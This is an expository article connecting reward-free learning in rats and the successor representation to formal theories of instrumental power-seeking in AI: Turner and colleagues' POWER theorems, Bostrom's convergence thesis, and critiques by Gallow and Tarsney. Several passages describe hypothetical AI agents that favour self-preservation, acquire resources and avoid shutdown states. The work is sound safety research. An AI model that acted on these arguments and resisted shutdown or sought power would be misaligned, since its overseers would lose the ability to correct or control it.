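# Learning the structure of an environment without reward, and its role in instrumental power-seeking

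## Learning about an environment before there is a reward

In reward-free learning, an agent, which may be an animal or a computer program, learns which states of its environment lead to which while no task reward marks one outcome as better than another. Power-seeking, as some researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) use the term, is moving towards states from which an agent could do well on many different goals. A person with money in the bank, for example, can pursue more goals than a person in handcuffs. The study of reward-free learning comes from animal psychology, and the study of power-seeking comes from work on AI safety. The two are connected by the question of whether an agent that has learned the structure of its environment without reward becomes more likely to find the states that serve many goals and to move towards them.

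### States, policies and rewards

Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes reinforcement learning as a class of methods for sequential decision making. An agent repeatedly picks an action and receives an observation from the environment, aiming to maximize its expected reward. Theorists often assume that the observation reveals the whole state of the environment, and that the past affects the future only through the present state. Such an environment is a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. It has a set of states $\mathcal{S}$, a set of actions $\mathcal{A}$ and a transition function $T$, where $T(s,a)$ gives the probability of each possible next state after action $a$ in state $s$. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, start from just these three pieces and call them a *rewardless MDP*. This is a fair picture of what a reward-free learner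 faces, because the environment is fully specified but the reward is not.

A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule that picks an action in each state. A *reward function* $R$ fills in the goal, by giving every state $s$ a number $R(s)$ that the agent receives whenever it is there. The *discount rate* $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, fixes how much later rewards count. A reward $t$ steps away counts for $\gamma^t$ of its face value, so at $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward ten steps off is worth about 35% of the same reward now. The *value* of a state under a policy is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from there:

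$$V_R^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t)\right]$$

Here $s_0 = s$ and the actions are chosen according to $\pi$. The *optimal value* $V_R^{*}(s)$ is the largest value that any policy achieves from $s$, and an optimal policy achieves it from every state. In a *terminal state*, every action leads back to the same state, so the agent never leaves and keeps receiving that state's reward at every step.

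Turner and colleagues also write value in another way, and it shows why learning without reward can be of any use. Follow policy $\pi$ from state $s$ and record, for every state $s'$, the expected number of visits to it, with later visits discounted. The result is the *visit distribution* $\mathbf{f}^{\pi,s}$. Value is then a sum over states of visits times reward:

$$V_R^{\pi}(s) = \sum_{s'} \mathbf{f}^{\pi,s}(s')\, R(s')$$

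The visit distribution depends on the transitions, the policy and the discount rate, but not on the reward. So an agent can learn the distribution without a reward, then use it to calculate the policy's value once $R$ is given. (The successor representation is a table of such distributions, with one row for each starting state.) The agent cannot work out in advance which policy is best, because that depends on $R$.

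### Rats in a maze without food

Psychologists were debating this kind of learning long before they could test it on computers. For much of the first half of the twentieth century, the leading account was stimulus-response theory, which held that experience strengthens the connection between a situation and a movement. According to *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, its proponents' favourite analogy was a telephone switchboard that connects incoming sensory signals to outgoing actions. If only reward can strengthen these connections, a rat that never finds food in a maze should learn almost nothing about the way through it.

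Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik published a test of that prediction in 1930. They put three groups of hungry rats through a maze, with one trial a day, as Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze* sets out. One group found food at the end on every trial. Another never found any. The remaining group found none for ten days, and then found food from the eleventh day on. The maze was a hard one. Swinging doors hid most of the junctions until the rat had pushed through, and curtains kept it from seeing that a wrong turn ended in a wall. A University of Central Florida teaching text, UCF's *Psych in Real Life*, gives these averages for wrong turns:

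| Group | Trial 1 | Trial 11 | Trial 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food on every trial | 30 | 8 | 5 |
| Food from trial 11 | 30 | 16 | 5 |
| No food on any trial | 30 | 16 | 16 |

The late-fed rats first found food at the end of trial 11, so trial 12 is the first that can show its effect. After that one meal, their wrong turns fell from 16 to 5, matching rats that had been fed after all eleven runs. They went on to run faster than the always-fed group, according to *Tell me why*, a 2024 article on episodic memory. The proportions in the table are more reliable than the units. The figures may not be raw counts of errors, because Tufts' *Discovery of the Learning/Performance distinction* plots the same experiment as average time multiplied by five, on an axis that also runs up to 30.

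Tolman called the effect *latent learning*, meaning learning that does not show in behaviour until the animal has a reason to use it. Ormrod (2008) explains that early behaviourists had equated learning with a change in behaviour, whereas Tolman distinguished the two. To explain the effect, he proposed that the rats had formed a "cognitive map" of the maze.

The rats that never got any food still cut their errors by almost half, as the bottom row of the table shows, which complicates the simplest reading of the experiment. *Tell me why* suggests that getting out of the maze was itself a small reward. Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks and found that they overclaimed. The errors he lists include saying that the experiments prove reinforcement is unnecessary for learning and that a cognitive map is the only possible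 explanation. A later experiment on cognitive maps also replicates poorly, according to the meta-analysis *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (2026). In that experiment, Tolman and his collaborators trained 56 rats to reach food by a roundabout runway, then closed it and tested whether the rats would take a direct path. Still, the drop in errors between trials 11 and 12 seems to be solid evidence that the rats had learned something during ten days without food that they could use almost at once, whether or not it was a map in any strong sense.

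What animals learn without reward depends on how they explore. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (Menezes, Zeng and Cheng, 2026) describes an experiment by Karn and Munn in which some rats explored a maze on trials that ended when they reached the empty spot where food would later be. Others explored for the same length of time, but the experimenters removed them from wherever they were. Both groups later learned the rewarded task faster than rats that had not explored, and the rats whose trials had ended at the future food site learned it fastest. Sutherland and Linggard tested rats in a pool with a hidden platform. Rats that had first learned a different platform location took longer to find the platform than rats that had never seen the pool, but once they had found it, they quickly overtook the inexperienced rats.

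Menezes and colleagues reproduced the broad pattern with an artificial agent that learns expected future visits to each place. In simulated environments, including a 14-unit T-maze like Tolman's, the agent had 50 trials with no reward and then 50 with a reward of 5 at the goal. Exploration that ended at the future goal helped more than random exploration, misdirected exploration or none. In the runs where trials ended at a set place, though, the simulation also repeatedly replayed the step from the goal to itself, to imitate the time that real rats spend shut in the goal box. Such experience contains no reward, but it favors some places over others, and the experimenters who arrange it know where the food will be.

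### Goals that call for the same means

A goal box with food in it is useful for one goal. The claim that some things are useful for nearly all goals comes from a different literature, where Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) calls it the *instrumental convergence thesis*. According to the thesis, attaining any of several instrumental values (things worth having for what they lead to) "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" for a wide variety of circumstances and final goals (things the agent wants for their own sake). Bostrom concludes that these values "are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents", and discusses five candidates: self-preservation, keeping one's present goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources. For example, more computers would be useful both to an agent that wants only to calculate digits of pi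 and to one that wants to count grains of sand.

Bostrom qualifies the instrumental convergence thesis more than its popular versions do. He dislikes the word "drive" for these values, because people don't have a drive to file tax returns, even though filing one helps with most other plans. The thesis also doesn't make an agent's particular actions easy to predict. Resources may not be worth acquiring for an agent that lacks the technology to exploit them, or whose competitors have already taken them. An agent with reliable advisers may not need much knowledge of its own, and information that will never change a decision has no instrumental value.

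Turner and colleagues wrote their paper partly in reply to critics who say that talk of power-hungry machines projects human motives onto software. They define POWER as, roughly, how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many reward functions. They prove that in environments with certain symmetries, for most reward functions, it is optimal to go where POWER is higher. The proof doesn't assume any human-like motive. But the theorems are about optimal policies, which already make the best possible use of the environment. They don't cover how the agent came to know the environment, and Turner and colleagues leave it to future work to extend the theory to policies that real systems learn.

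Reward-free learning might help fill that gap by teaching an agent how the parts of its environment connect. Bostrom argues that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise its instrumental reasons, and an agent can hardly recognise a means it has never come across. But reward-free learning might also help very little, because both Bostrom's argument and the theorems begin with an agent that has a goal, and a reward-free learner has no task goal yet.

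### Three senses of "finding"

An agent can "find" a useful state in three senses. It can *represent* the state, meaning that something in what it has learned marks the state as leading to many others. It can be able to *reach* the state, meaning that it has a policy that gets there reliably. Or it can *choose* the state, meaning that it takes the action that leads there when it could have taken another.

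Knowing that a place leads to many others, being able to reach it, and choosing to go there do not always occur together. A hiker may know from a map that a pass connects three valleys but be unable to climb it. A commuter may change trains at the country's busiest junction every morning without noticing how many lines meet there. Someone who knows the junction well and can get to it may still stay at home. Only choosing counts as power-seeking as Turner and colleagues define it, because they apply the term to actions, and always in comparison with another action.

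Tolman and Honzik's late-fed rats show the difference between having knowledge and acting on it. On trial 11 they were still blundering into dead ends, but a day later they mostly avoided them. They had probably learned much of the maze already, since one run seems too little to learn most of it, and the food gave them a reason to use what they knew. The experiment cannot show whether a rat that knew the maze well, but had no food to look for, would have drifted towards the junctions from which it could reach the most places.

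We can pose that question exactly in an environment with six states. The agent begins at the *start*, where it can go left to a *dead end* or right to a *hub*. From the hub, it can go to one of three endings, *A*, *B* or *C*. The dead end and the three endings are terminal states. Each action always has the same result, and the agent cannot wait at the start or the hub, or go back. The dead end is one step from the start, and the three endings are two steps away. Turner and colleagues use a somewhat richer example, which also has a left, a right and a terminal state, but includes loops in which the agent can stay.

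No state has a reward yet. If a reward later appears only at A, B or C, the agent has to pass through the hub to collect it. If the reward appears only at the dead end, going to the hub is a mistake that the agent cannot undo. Suppose the agent has wandered through this environment many times, starting afresh after each run. It may have learned that the hub leads to three endings and the dead end to none, and it may have a reliable route to each of the six states. It could still go to the dead end half the time if nothing in its rule for choosing actions favours the hub.

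## Power as the ability to achieve many goals

An agent that fully knows the six-state environment can't tell whether to go left or right until it has a reward. Turner and colleagues address this with POWER, an average over many reward functions. They define this average using visit distributions.

### From visits to POWER

To write a visit distribution as a formula, let $\mathbf{e}_s$ be a list with one entry per state, with a 1 for state $s$ and a 0 for every other state. Then

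$$\mathbf{f}^{\pi,s}(\gamma) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{e}_{s_t}\right]$$

The set $\mathcal{F}(s)$ contains every visit distribution that an agent can produce from $s$ by following some policy. (Turner and colleagues consider only policies that always take the same action in the same state.) The dead end has one distribution, since the agent stays there whatever it does. At $\gamma = 0.9$, that distribution has 10 discounted visits to the dead end. The hub has three distributions, each with 1 visit to the hub and 9 to one of the endings. The start has four. Going left gives 1 visit to the start and 9 to the dead end, while going right gives 1 to the start, 0.9 to the hub and 8.1 to one of the three endings. The visits in each distribution add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 here.

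Once the agent knows its reward function, its best policy is the one whose visits, multiplied by the rewards, give the largest sum. The *average optimal value* of a state is the average of that largest sum over reward functions from some distribution $\mathcal{D}$:

$$V^*_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\mathbf{f}\in\mathcal{F}(s)} \sum_{s'} \mathbf{f}(s')\,R(s')\right]$$

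The maximum is taken inside the average, so the agent learns its goal before it picks its policy. If rewards are independent and have the same distribution in every state, an agent that had to commit to a policy before learning its goal would do equally well, on average, from any state. The hub is therefore better than the dead end only for an agent that can fit its behaviour to the reward.

Average optimal value is not quite a measure of power, though. It includes the reward of the state where the agent already is, over which the agent has no control. It also tends to grow without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1, because the total number of discounted visits does. Turner and colleagues therefore subtract the initial reward and rescale what is left:

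$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[V_R^*(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Without the initial visit, $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ visits remain, and the factor in front scales that total to 1. POWER is therefore a weighted average of the rewards the agent collects from the next step onwards, on the same scale as those rewards. It also varies continuously with $\gamma$, up to and including the limits at 0 and 1.

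Everything in the formula except $\mathcal{D}$ comes from the environment's transitions. A reward-free learner with an accurate model of those transitions could therefore calculate POWER by making up reward functions and solving for the best policy under each. But the definition gives the learner no reason to do this or to act on the result.

### The hub and the dead end

Let each of the six states have an independent reward, uniform between 0 and 1. The largest of $n$ such rewards is $n/(n+1)$ on average. From the dead end, the agent can collect only one reward, so its POWER there is 1/2. From the hub, it can take the best of three, so its POWER is 3/4. From the start, it chooses between the dead end's reward and a weighted average of the hub's reward and the best ending's reward, $(1-\gamma)R(\text{hub}) + \gamma \max(R(A), R(B), R(C))$. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the hub's weight goes to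 0, so the agent gets the best of four rewards and its POWER approaches 4/5.

An action *seeks more POWER* than another if the expected POWER of the state it leads to is at least as high. Going right therefore seeks more POWER than going left, but it can still lower the agent's POWER. When $\gamma$ is above about 0.75, the start has more POWER than the hub, so both moves reduce it, though going right reduces it less.

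The *optimality probability* of an action is the share of reward functions for which some optimal policy takes it. If the mixture is worth $x$, the dead end's reward is below $x$ with probability $x$. The optimality probability of "right" is therefore the average value of the mixture, $(1-\gamma)/2 + 3\gamma/4 = 1/2 + \gamma/4$.

| Discount rate | POWER at the dead end | POWER at the hub | POWER at the start | Probability that "right" is optimal |
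|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 62.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 72.5% |
| near 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 75% |

The top row shows that agents are not always more likely to seek a state with more POWER. An agent that cares only about the next step gives no weight to the endings, so it is as likely to prefer the dead end as the hub, even though the hub has much more POWER at every discount rate.

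### What "most reward functions" means

These figures depend on the choice of $\mathcal{D}$. If the reward is always 1 at the dead end and 0 everywhere else, the dead end has a POWER of 1 and the hub has a POWER of 0. Turner and colleagues note this dependence and look for statements that hold whatever distribution one starts from.

The *orbit* of a reward function is the set of all reward functions you can get by rearranging its rewards among the states. Suppose that the four terminal states get the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order, and that $\gamma$ is so close to 1 that the rewards at the start and the hub don't matter. There are 24 possible orders. Going left is optimal in the 6 that give the dead end the 4, and going right is optimal in the other 18. The counts are the same for any four distinct rewards.

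In the theorems, "right beats left for most reward functions" means that in every orbit, at least as many members strictly favour right as strictly favour left. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote among the orbit's members. Indifferent members don't count for either side, and a draw is enough, so "most" is weaker here than in ordinary speech. The same definition covers distributions over reward functions, whose orbits consist of reshuffled distributions. If rewards are independent and identically distributed, reshuffling changes nothing, so the orbit has a single member and the inequality has to hold for that distribution itself. If state $x$ has more POWER than $y$ for most distributions, and $y$ has more than $z$ for most distributions, $x$ need not have more than $z$ for most distributions, because the two comparisons may hold for different distributions.

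The proofs work by swapping rewards. If left is strictly optimal, the dead end has a higher reward than A, B and C. Swapping the rewards of the dead end and A gives A the highest reward, so right becomes strictly optimal. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so each one that favors left can be paired with its own counterpart that favors right. Left therefore can't be strictly optimal for more reward functions than right.

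In this example, 18 orders favour right and only 6 favour left. Exchanging the dead end's reward with A's turns the 6 orders that favour left into 6 that favour right. Exchanging it with B's gives another 6, and with C's the remaining 6. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) also proves lower bounds on the strength of this tendency. As the power at stake increases, a greater proportion of settings lead to power-seeking. The paper extends the results beyond optimal policies as well.

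### The symmetries that the theorems need

The swap works only if the environment has a certain symmetry. A set $X$ of visit distributions *contains a copy* of a set $Y$ if swapping certain pairs of states turns every member of $Y$ into a member of $X$. According to proposition 6.6, if $\mathcal{F}(s)$ contains a copy of $\mathcal{F}(s')$, then $s$ has at least as much POWER as $s'$ for most distributions over reward functions, at every discount rate. The copy can leave out any visit distribution of $s'$ that isn't strictly the best for some reward function.

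The hub and the dead end fail this condition. Every visit distribution from the hub includes one visit to the hub followed by a permanent stay in another state, while the only one from the dead end involves a single state, so no exchange of states can turn one into the other. The condition holds if the agent can also wait at the hub for as long as it likes, because waiting there forever is an exact copy of staying at the dead end. This change also raises the hub's POWER to 4/5, since the agent now has four places to settle.

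Proposition 6.9 compares two actions, $a$ and $a'$, when the visit distributions that begin with $a$ contain a copy of those that begin with $a'$. If the agent cannot return to its current state after taking $a'$, then $a$ seeks at least as much POWER as $a'$ for most distributions. If the agent can reach the states beyond the two actions only by taking one of them, or an equivalent action, in its current state, then $a$ is at least as likely as $a'$ to be optimal for most distributions. Both conclusions hold at every discount rate. When the agent is allowed to wait at the hub, "right" and "left" meet all these conditions.

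If the agent cannot wait, the conclusion about optimal actions can be false. For example, there are 720 ways to assign six penalties of −1, −100, −10,000 and so on, each a hundred times worse than the last, to the six states. At $\gamma = 0.9$, going left is better whenever the dead end is less bad than the hub, or less bad than all three endings. This is true in 396 of the 720 orders, so left is optimal more often than right. An agent that goes right has to spend one step at the hub, and with penalties this far apart, that step alone can make going right worse. If the agent can wait at the hub, each action is optimal in 360 orders, a tie that proposition 6.9 allows.

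Turner and colleagues describe these symmetries as hard to satisfy, but theorem 6.13 has weaker conditions. It concerns agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future, so only the states where they spend their time in the long run matter. Turner and colleagues call a long-run pattern of visits a *recurrent state distribution*. Suppose a set of these patterns contains a copy of a smaller set, and neither set shares any states with the remaining patterns that could be strictly best. Then for most reward functions, ending up in the larger set is at least as likely to be optimal. The original six-state environment meets these conditions because the agent can settle in three places on the right and only one on the left.

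Corollary 6.14 applies this to a single state in which the agent can stay. If the agent could stay in at least one other state instead, then for most reward functions, ending up somewhere other than the given state is at least as good. If there are two or more alternatives, the reverse cannot hold. In the video game Pac-Man, dying leads to one "game over" state, while a living player can still reach thousands of other long-run patterns. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, including many unrelated to the game's score. Turner and colleagues draw the same conclusion about shutdown when a terminal state represents it. The corollary is much weaker for states that the agent can leave again. It implies that a robot tends not to stay forever at one particular spot in a room, but the robot may still pass through that spot repeatedly.

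### When seeking POWER is a detour

Optimal policies pursue value and POWER is an average of optimal values, but an action that leads to more POWER can still be less likely to be optimal, so the tendency of optimal policies to seek POWER is not true by definition. Turner and colleagues give a counterexample in proposition B.1. With a discount rate of 1 and independent uniform rewards, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3, but the first action is optimal with probability only 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3.

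In one environment, an agent can go to a lounge or a corridor. It can stay in the lounge forever or move on to the corridor, which leads to two terminal exits, X and Y. An agent in the lounge can therefore end up in any of three places, and its POWER is 3/4. An agent in the corridor can end up only at X or Y, and its POWER is 2/3. But going to the lounge is the better choice only if the lounge is the best of the three places, which has a probability of 1/3. Otherwise, going through the lounge only delays the agent's arrival at X or Y.

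POWER measures how much reward the agent could get on average across goals, while optimality probability measures how often an action is optimal. The lounge gives an agent access to everything the corridor does and one thing more, but most goals don't require the extra thing. Theorem 6.13 doesn't show which is optimal more often, because it concerns where the agent ends up, and the lounge and the corridor lead to the same two exits. The theorem does show this at a fork where each action leads to a separate set of destinations and one set contains a copy of the other. Turner and colleagues think such forks are reasonably common where actions are irreversible.

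An agent that learns structure without reward therefore could not predict where it will go when it is later given goals just by identifying the states with the most POWER. It would also have to know whether those states lie on the way to those goals.

### POWER on a grid

POWER also varies between places that the agent can freely leave. For example, suppose an agent on a three-by-three grid can stay put or move to a neighbouring cell, and rewards are again independent and uniform. If the agent looks only one step ahead, its POWER depends on how many cells it can be in next. In a corner it has three options, so its POWER is 3/4. In the middle of an edge its POWER is 4/5, and in the centre it is 5/6. In a maze, the same calculation gives 2/3 at a dead end, 3/4 in a corridor, and 4/5 at a junction where three passages meet.

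A far-sighted agent can walk to the best cell in the maze, wherever it is, and stay there, so it misses out on the best reward only during the walk. Its POWER in a cell therefore depends on the average distance from that cell to all the others. A junction in a remote corner of the maze has high POWER for a short-sighted agent, but a far-sighted agent can have more POWER in a plain corridor near the middle. The differences in POWER between cells also become very small for a far-sighted agent. On the three-by-three grid, POWER approaches 9/10 in every cell as $\gamma$ approaches 1. How powerful a state is compared with others therefore depends on the agent's discount rate as well as on the map.

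### Whose goals to count

Counting the members of an orbit gives each one equal weight, but people who build agents do not choose reward functions at random. In the six-state environment, 18 orders favour right and 6 favour left. If each of the 6 is more than three times as likely as each of the 18, the reward function is more likely to favour left. Designers who want a robot to return to its dock might easily produce such odds. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some members of an orbit may be more likely than others. People generally have credences over possible rewards, as *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes, and counting permutations does not measure those credences.

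Turner and colleagues reply that counting reward functions is a sensible starting point for someone who knows nothing about the reward function. They grant that designers usually try to specify a good one, but suspect that it may be hard to find reward functions that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. That seems reasonable, but it is a guess about designers that the theorem about orbits doesn't prove. The formal results also assume a finite environment that the agent can fully observe. For agents that don't know the best policies, Turner and colleagues define a separate measure, suboptimal POWER.

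In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose goals are random. Sia's desires assign a number to every way the world could turn out. Gallow assumes that these numbers are independent, and that each has the same average and is as likely to lie a given distance above it as below. If Sia then faces a one-off choice between any two acts, it is equally likely to prefer either, even if one of them is acquiring a fortune.

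With three or more acts to choose from, Sia is more likely to choose one that leaves less to chance, if the utilities of different worlds also follow the same normal distribution. If act $A$ leads to world $W$ with probability $P_A(W)$, the spread of its possible expected utilities is proportional to $\sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2}$, which is 1 for an act with a certain outcome and about 0.71 for a coin toss between two outcomes. A gamble averages the utilities of its possible outcomes, so its expected utility is less likely to be extreme. An act with a certain outcome is therefore more likely to be the best option, and also more likely to be the worst.

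None of this contradicts the hub example, because moving right in that example leads to a further choice rather than being a one-off act. Gallow finds the same effect in a game where Sia can take today's prize and stop, or wait for tomorrow's. With ten prizes, today's is the best only one time in ten, so Sia will probably wait. He accepts that random desires produce a bias towards choices that allow more choices later.

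He denies that this amounts to a bias towards power or survival in any ordinary sense. In his most striking case, Sia can take a safe course that ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Other things being equal, a Sia that commits to a whole plan in advance is much more likely to pick up the gun, since many more plans begin that way. Picking up the gun also leads to higher expected POWER if we model safety and death as terminal states with independent uniform rewards, because each then has a POWER of 1/2, while surviving with another choice to make has more. A critic could fairly answer that someone who stays alive normally has plenty of choices left, which the example removes by ending the game, but this only confirms that POWER depends on which futures the modeller includes.

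Gallow also distinguishes having something from pursuing it. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his aims, but he won't try to become one because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. Having more options can also be a disadvantage, since deciding takes longer and other people may become resentful. The optimal agents in the theorems lose nothing by deliberating.

The weakest part of Gallow's analysis is probably the assumption that an agent's desires for different outcomes are independent. An agent that values one outcome will usually value similar outcomes too. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow answered objections to his distribution by asking which one he should use instead. He wrote that he had picked the most natural one he could think of, and that he was trying to be charitable to the instrumental convergence thesis, which he read in light of the claim that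 intelligence and goals are independent. His question is a fair challenge to anyone who says that "most goals" favour power, including those who count permutations.

### Choices that power cannot rank

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to assume as little as possible about the distribution over utility functions. His agents move through a decision tree and care only about the final outcome. At each position in the tree, an agent has a set of *lotteries* (probability distributions over outcomes) that it can bring about by its later choices. He requires that reshuffling utilities among outcomes doesn't change a utility function's probability, that no utility function is ruled out, and that the agent almost certainly isn't indifferent between all outcomes.

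On these assumptions, a random agent clearly favours the more powerful position in some comparisons. If one position offers every lottery that another does and some more, the agent is more likely than not to choose it. If it extends the other's set of lotteries in every direction, as extra money might, the agent will almost certainly choose it. If it offers only a reshuffled copy of the other's lotteries plus some more, which is close to the symmetry that Turner and colleagues use, the agent is at least as likely to choose it as the other, but not always more likely.

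Gallow had warned that if we define power as the ability to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, it is trivially worth having, just as free birthday candles are. Tarsney replies that his results are elementary but still informative. They imply that agents may give something up or take a risk to gain more power. With some idealisation, they also cover familiar cases such as survival, since a living agent could usually do nothing and get the same outcome as if it had died.

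Most real choices, however, open some possibilities and close others, which makes positions harder to rank. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. With a *veto*, an agent can rule out one outcome and get each of the others with probability 1/3. With a *boost*, it can raise one outcome to probability 1/2 and leave the others at 1/6. An agent that is easy to please, with one outcome worth 0 and the rest worth 1, gets an expected utility of 1 from the veto and 5/6 from the boost. An agent that is hard to please, with one outcome worth 1 and the rest worth 0, gets 1/3 from the veto and 1/2 from the boost. So without knowing what kinds of utility function are common, we can't say which position a random agent is more likely to prefer. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all positions can avoid this problem.

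POWER can rank every pair of states only because someone has supplied the distribution $\mathcal{D}$. Averaged over independent uniform utilities, as in the six-state example, the veto and the boost are both worth exactly 0.6, but a slight shift towards agents that are easy or hard to please breaks the tie. An agent could learn every transition in its environment without reward and still be unable to tell which of the two positions is more useful for its future goals.

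The exception is an agent that could achieve absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever its utilities, an agent can do no better than to have absolute power, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. He thinks instrumental convergence could predict a good deal about agents with a real chance of gaining that much power. It would predict relatively little about agents in a world like the present one, where nobody can hope for absolute power, and seeking power is risky and can require an agent to give up other things it wants, such as a quiet private life.

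## The successor representation

To calculate POWER, an agent needs the visit distributions of many policies. A reward-free learner that follows one policy can at least learn that policy's visit distributions, and Dayan (1993) proposed a way to do so in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*. His *successor representation*, or SR, describes each state by where the agent is likely to go from there, so that two states are similar if similar states tend to follow them. Distance on a map can be a poor guide to this similarity. As Vértes and Sahani (2019) note in *A neurally plausible model learns successor representations in partially observable environments*, two neighbouring places may have very different values if there is a barrier between them.

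### The table and its rows

The SR of a policy $\pi$ is a table with a row and a column for every state. The entry in row $s$ and column $s'$ is the expected discounted number of visits to $s'$ by an agent that starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$:

$$M^{\pi}(s,s') = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, p^{\pi}_t(s' \mid s)$$

Here $p^{\pi}_t(s' \mid s)$ is the probability that the agent is in $s'$ after $t$ steps. Let $\mathbf{P}^{\pi}$ be the matrix of probabilities that an agent following $\pi$ moves from one state to another in a single step. The $t$-th power of this matrix gives the probabilities for $t$ steps, so the whole table is

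$$\mathbf{M}^{\pi} = \mathbf{I} + \gamma \mathbf{P}^{\pi} + \gamma^2 (\mathbf{P}^{\pi})^2 + \dots = (\mathbf{I} - \gamma \mathbf{P}^{\pi})^{-1}$$

where the identity matrix $\mathbf{I}$ accounts for the visit at time 0.

Suppose that the agent in the six-state environment chooses at random, going left or right with equal probability at the start and to each ending with probability 1/3 at the hub. At $\gamma = 0.9$, its SR is:

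| From | Start | Hub | Dead end | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0.45 | 4.5 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 10 |
| Hub | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Dead end | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The rows for B and C look like the one for A. In the top row, the agent reaches the hub half the time, one step late, which gives 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 visits. It reaches the dead end equally often but then stays there, which gives 0.5 × 9 = 4.5. It reaches each ending one time in six, two steps late, which gives 8.1/6 = 1.35.

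Once the agent knows the reward of every state, it can calculate the value of any state by multiplying each expected number of visits in that state's row by the reward of the state visited, then adding the results (a dot product). If A has a reward of 1 and every other state has 0, the start is worth 1.35, the hub 3 and the dead end 0. If the reward moves to the dead end, these values become 4.5, 0 and 10. The agent doesn't have to relearn any of the table. This would explain how Tolman and Honzik's rats could change their behaviour after a single meal. Menezes and colleagues tested a simulated agent on a similar maze, and it learned expected visits of this kind.

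Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, contrast the SR with a full model of the environment. An agent with a full model can work out the answer to almost any question about the future, given enough time. An agent with an SR has stored the answers to some of these questions, so it can act quickly, but only when those are the answers it needs.

### Learning the table from experience

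The agent can learn the SR without knowing $\mathbf{P}^{\pi}$, by *temporal-difference learning*. After each step from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$, it adjusts every entry $j$ in the row of the state it has just left:

$$M(s_t, j) \leftarrow M(s_t, j) + \eta\left[\mathbb{1}[s_t = j] + \gamma M(s_{t+1}, j) - M(s_t, j)\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{1}[s_t = j]$ is 1 if $j$ is the state the agent has just left and 0 otherwise, and $\eta$, a number between 0 and 1, sets the size of the adjustment. The bracket contains a prediction error, the difference between the old prediction and a better one that uses the latest step. Machado, Barreto and colleagues note in *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation* (2021) that this is the usual rule for learning values, with visits in place of rewards.

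Suppose the table begins with all zeros, $\eta$ is 0.5, and the agent goes from the start through the hub to A on three runs in a row. When it first leaves the start, the hub's row is still all zeros, so the start's row gains only an entry for the start. By the second run, the hub's row contains an entry for the hub, so the start's row gains 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225 visits to the hub. The start's row doesn't gain an entry for A until the third run. Each run extends the start's predictions by only one state along the path, so a useful state many steps away takes many runs to appear in the start's row.

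An agent can speed this up with an *eligibility trace*, a fading record of the states it has recently visited. If it updates the rows for all these states at every step, A can enter the start's row on the first run. In *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior*, Kahn, Bassett and Daw (2025) investigated which method people use. They analysed an experiment in which people pressed keys as quickly as they could to identify 1,500 stimuli, one after another. The order of the stimuli came from a random walk on a network, and people tend to respond faster to a stimulus they expect. Kahn and colleagues estimated a parameter that is 0 if people only chain single steps together and 1 if they rely fully on traces. The estimates were between 0.64 and 0.79 in the three kinds of network tested. People were also about 30 milliseconds faster when a trace, but not chaining, would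 have strengthened the right expectation.

The same data are a reason for caution about how much the SR explains. A model that tracked only how often each stimulus had appeared recently, regardless of what came before it, predicted reaction times better than the SR did. A model that combined the two predicted them best.

### Rows as visit distributions

Each row of the SR is a visit distribution as Turner and colleagues define it, so $M^{\pi}(s,\cdot) = \mathbf{f}^{\pi,s}$ for any policy $\pi$. The entry for $s'$ in the average of $\mathbf{e}_{s_t}$ is the probability that the agent is in $s'$ at time $t$, so both definitions add up the same discounted probabilities.

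The random walker's rows are averages of distributions in the sets $\mathcal{F}(s)$ that define POWER. The hub's row, for example, averages three distributions that each have one visit to the hub and nine to a single ending. The rows are not in the sets, because Turner and colleagues consider only policies that always take the same action in the same state. But for any reward function, an average of distributions can't yield more reward than the best of them, so POWER would be the same if random policies counted too.

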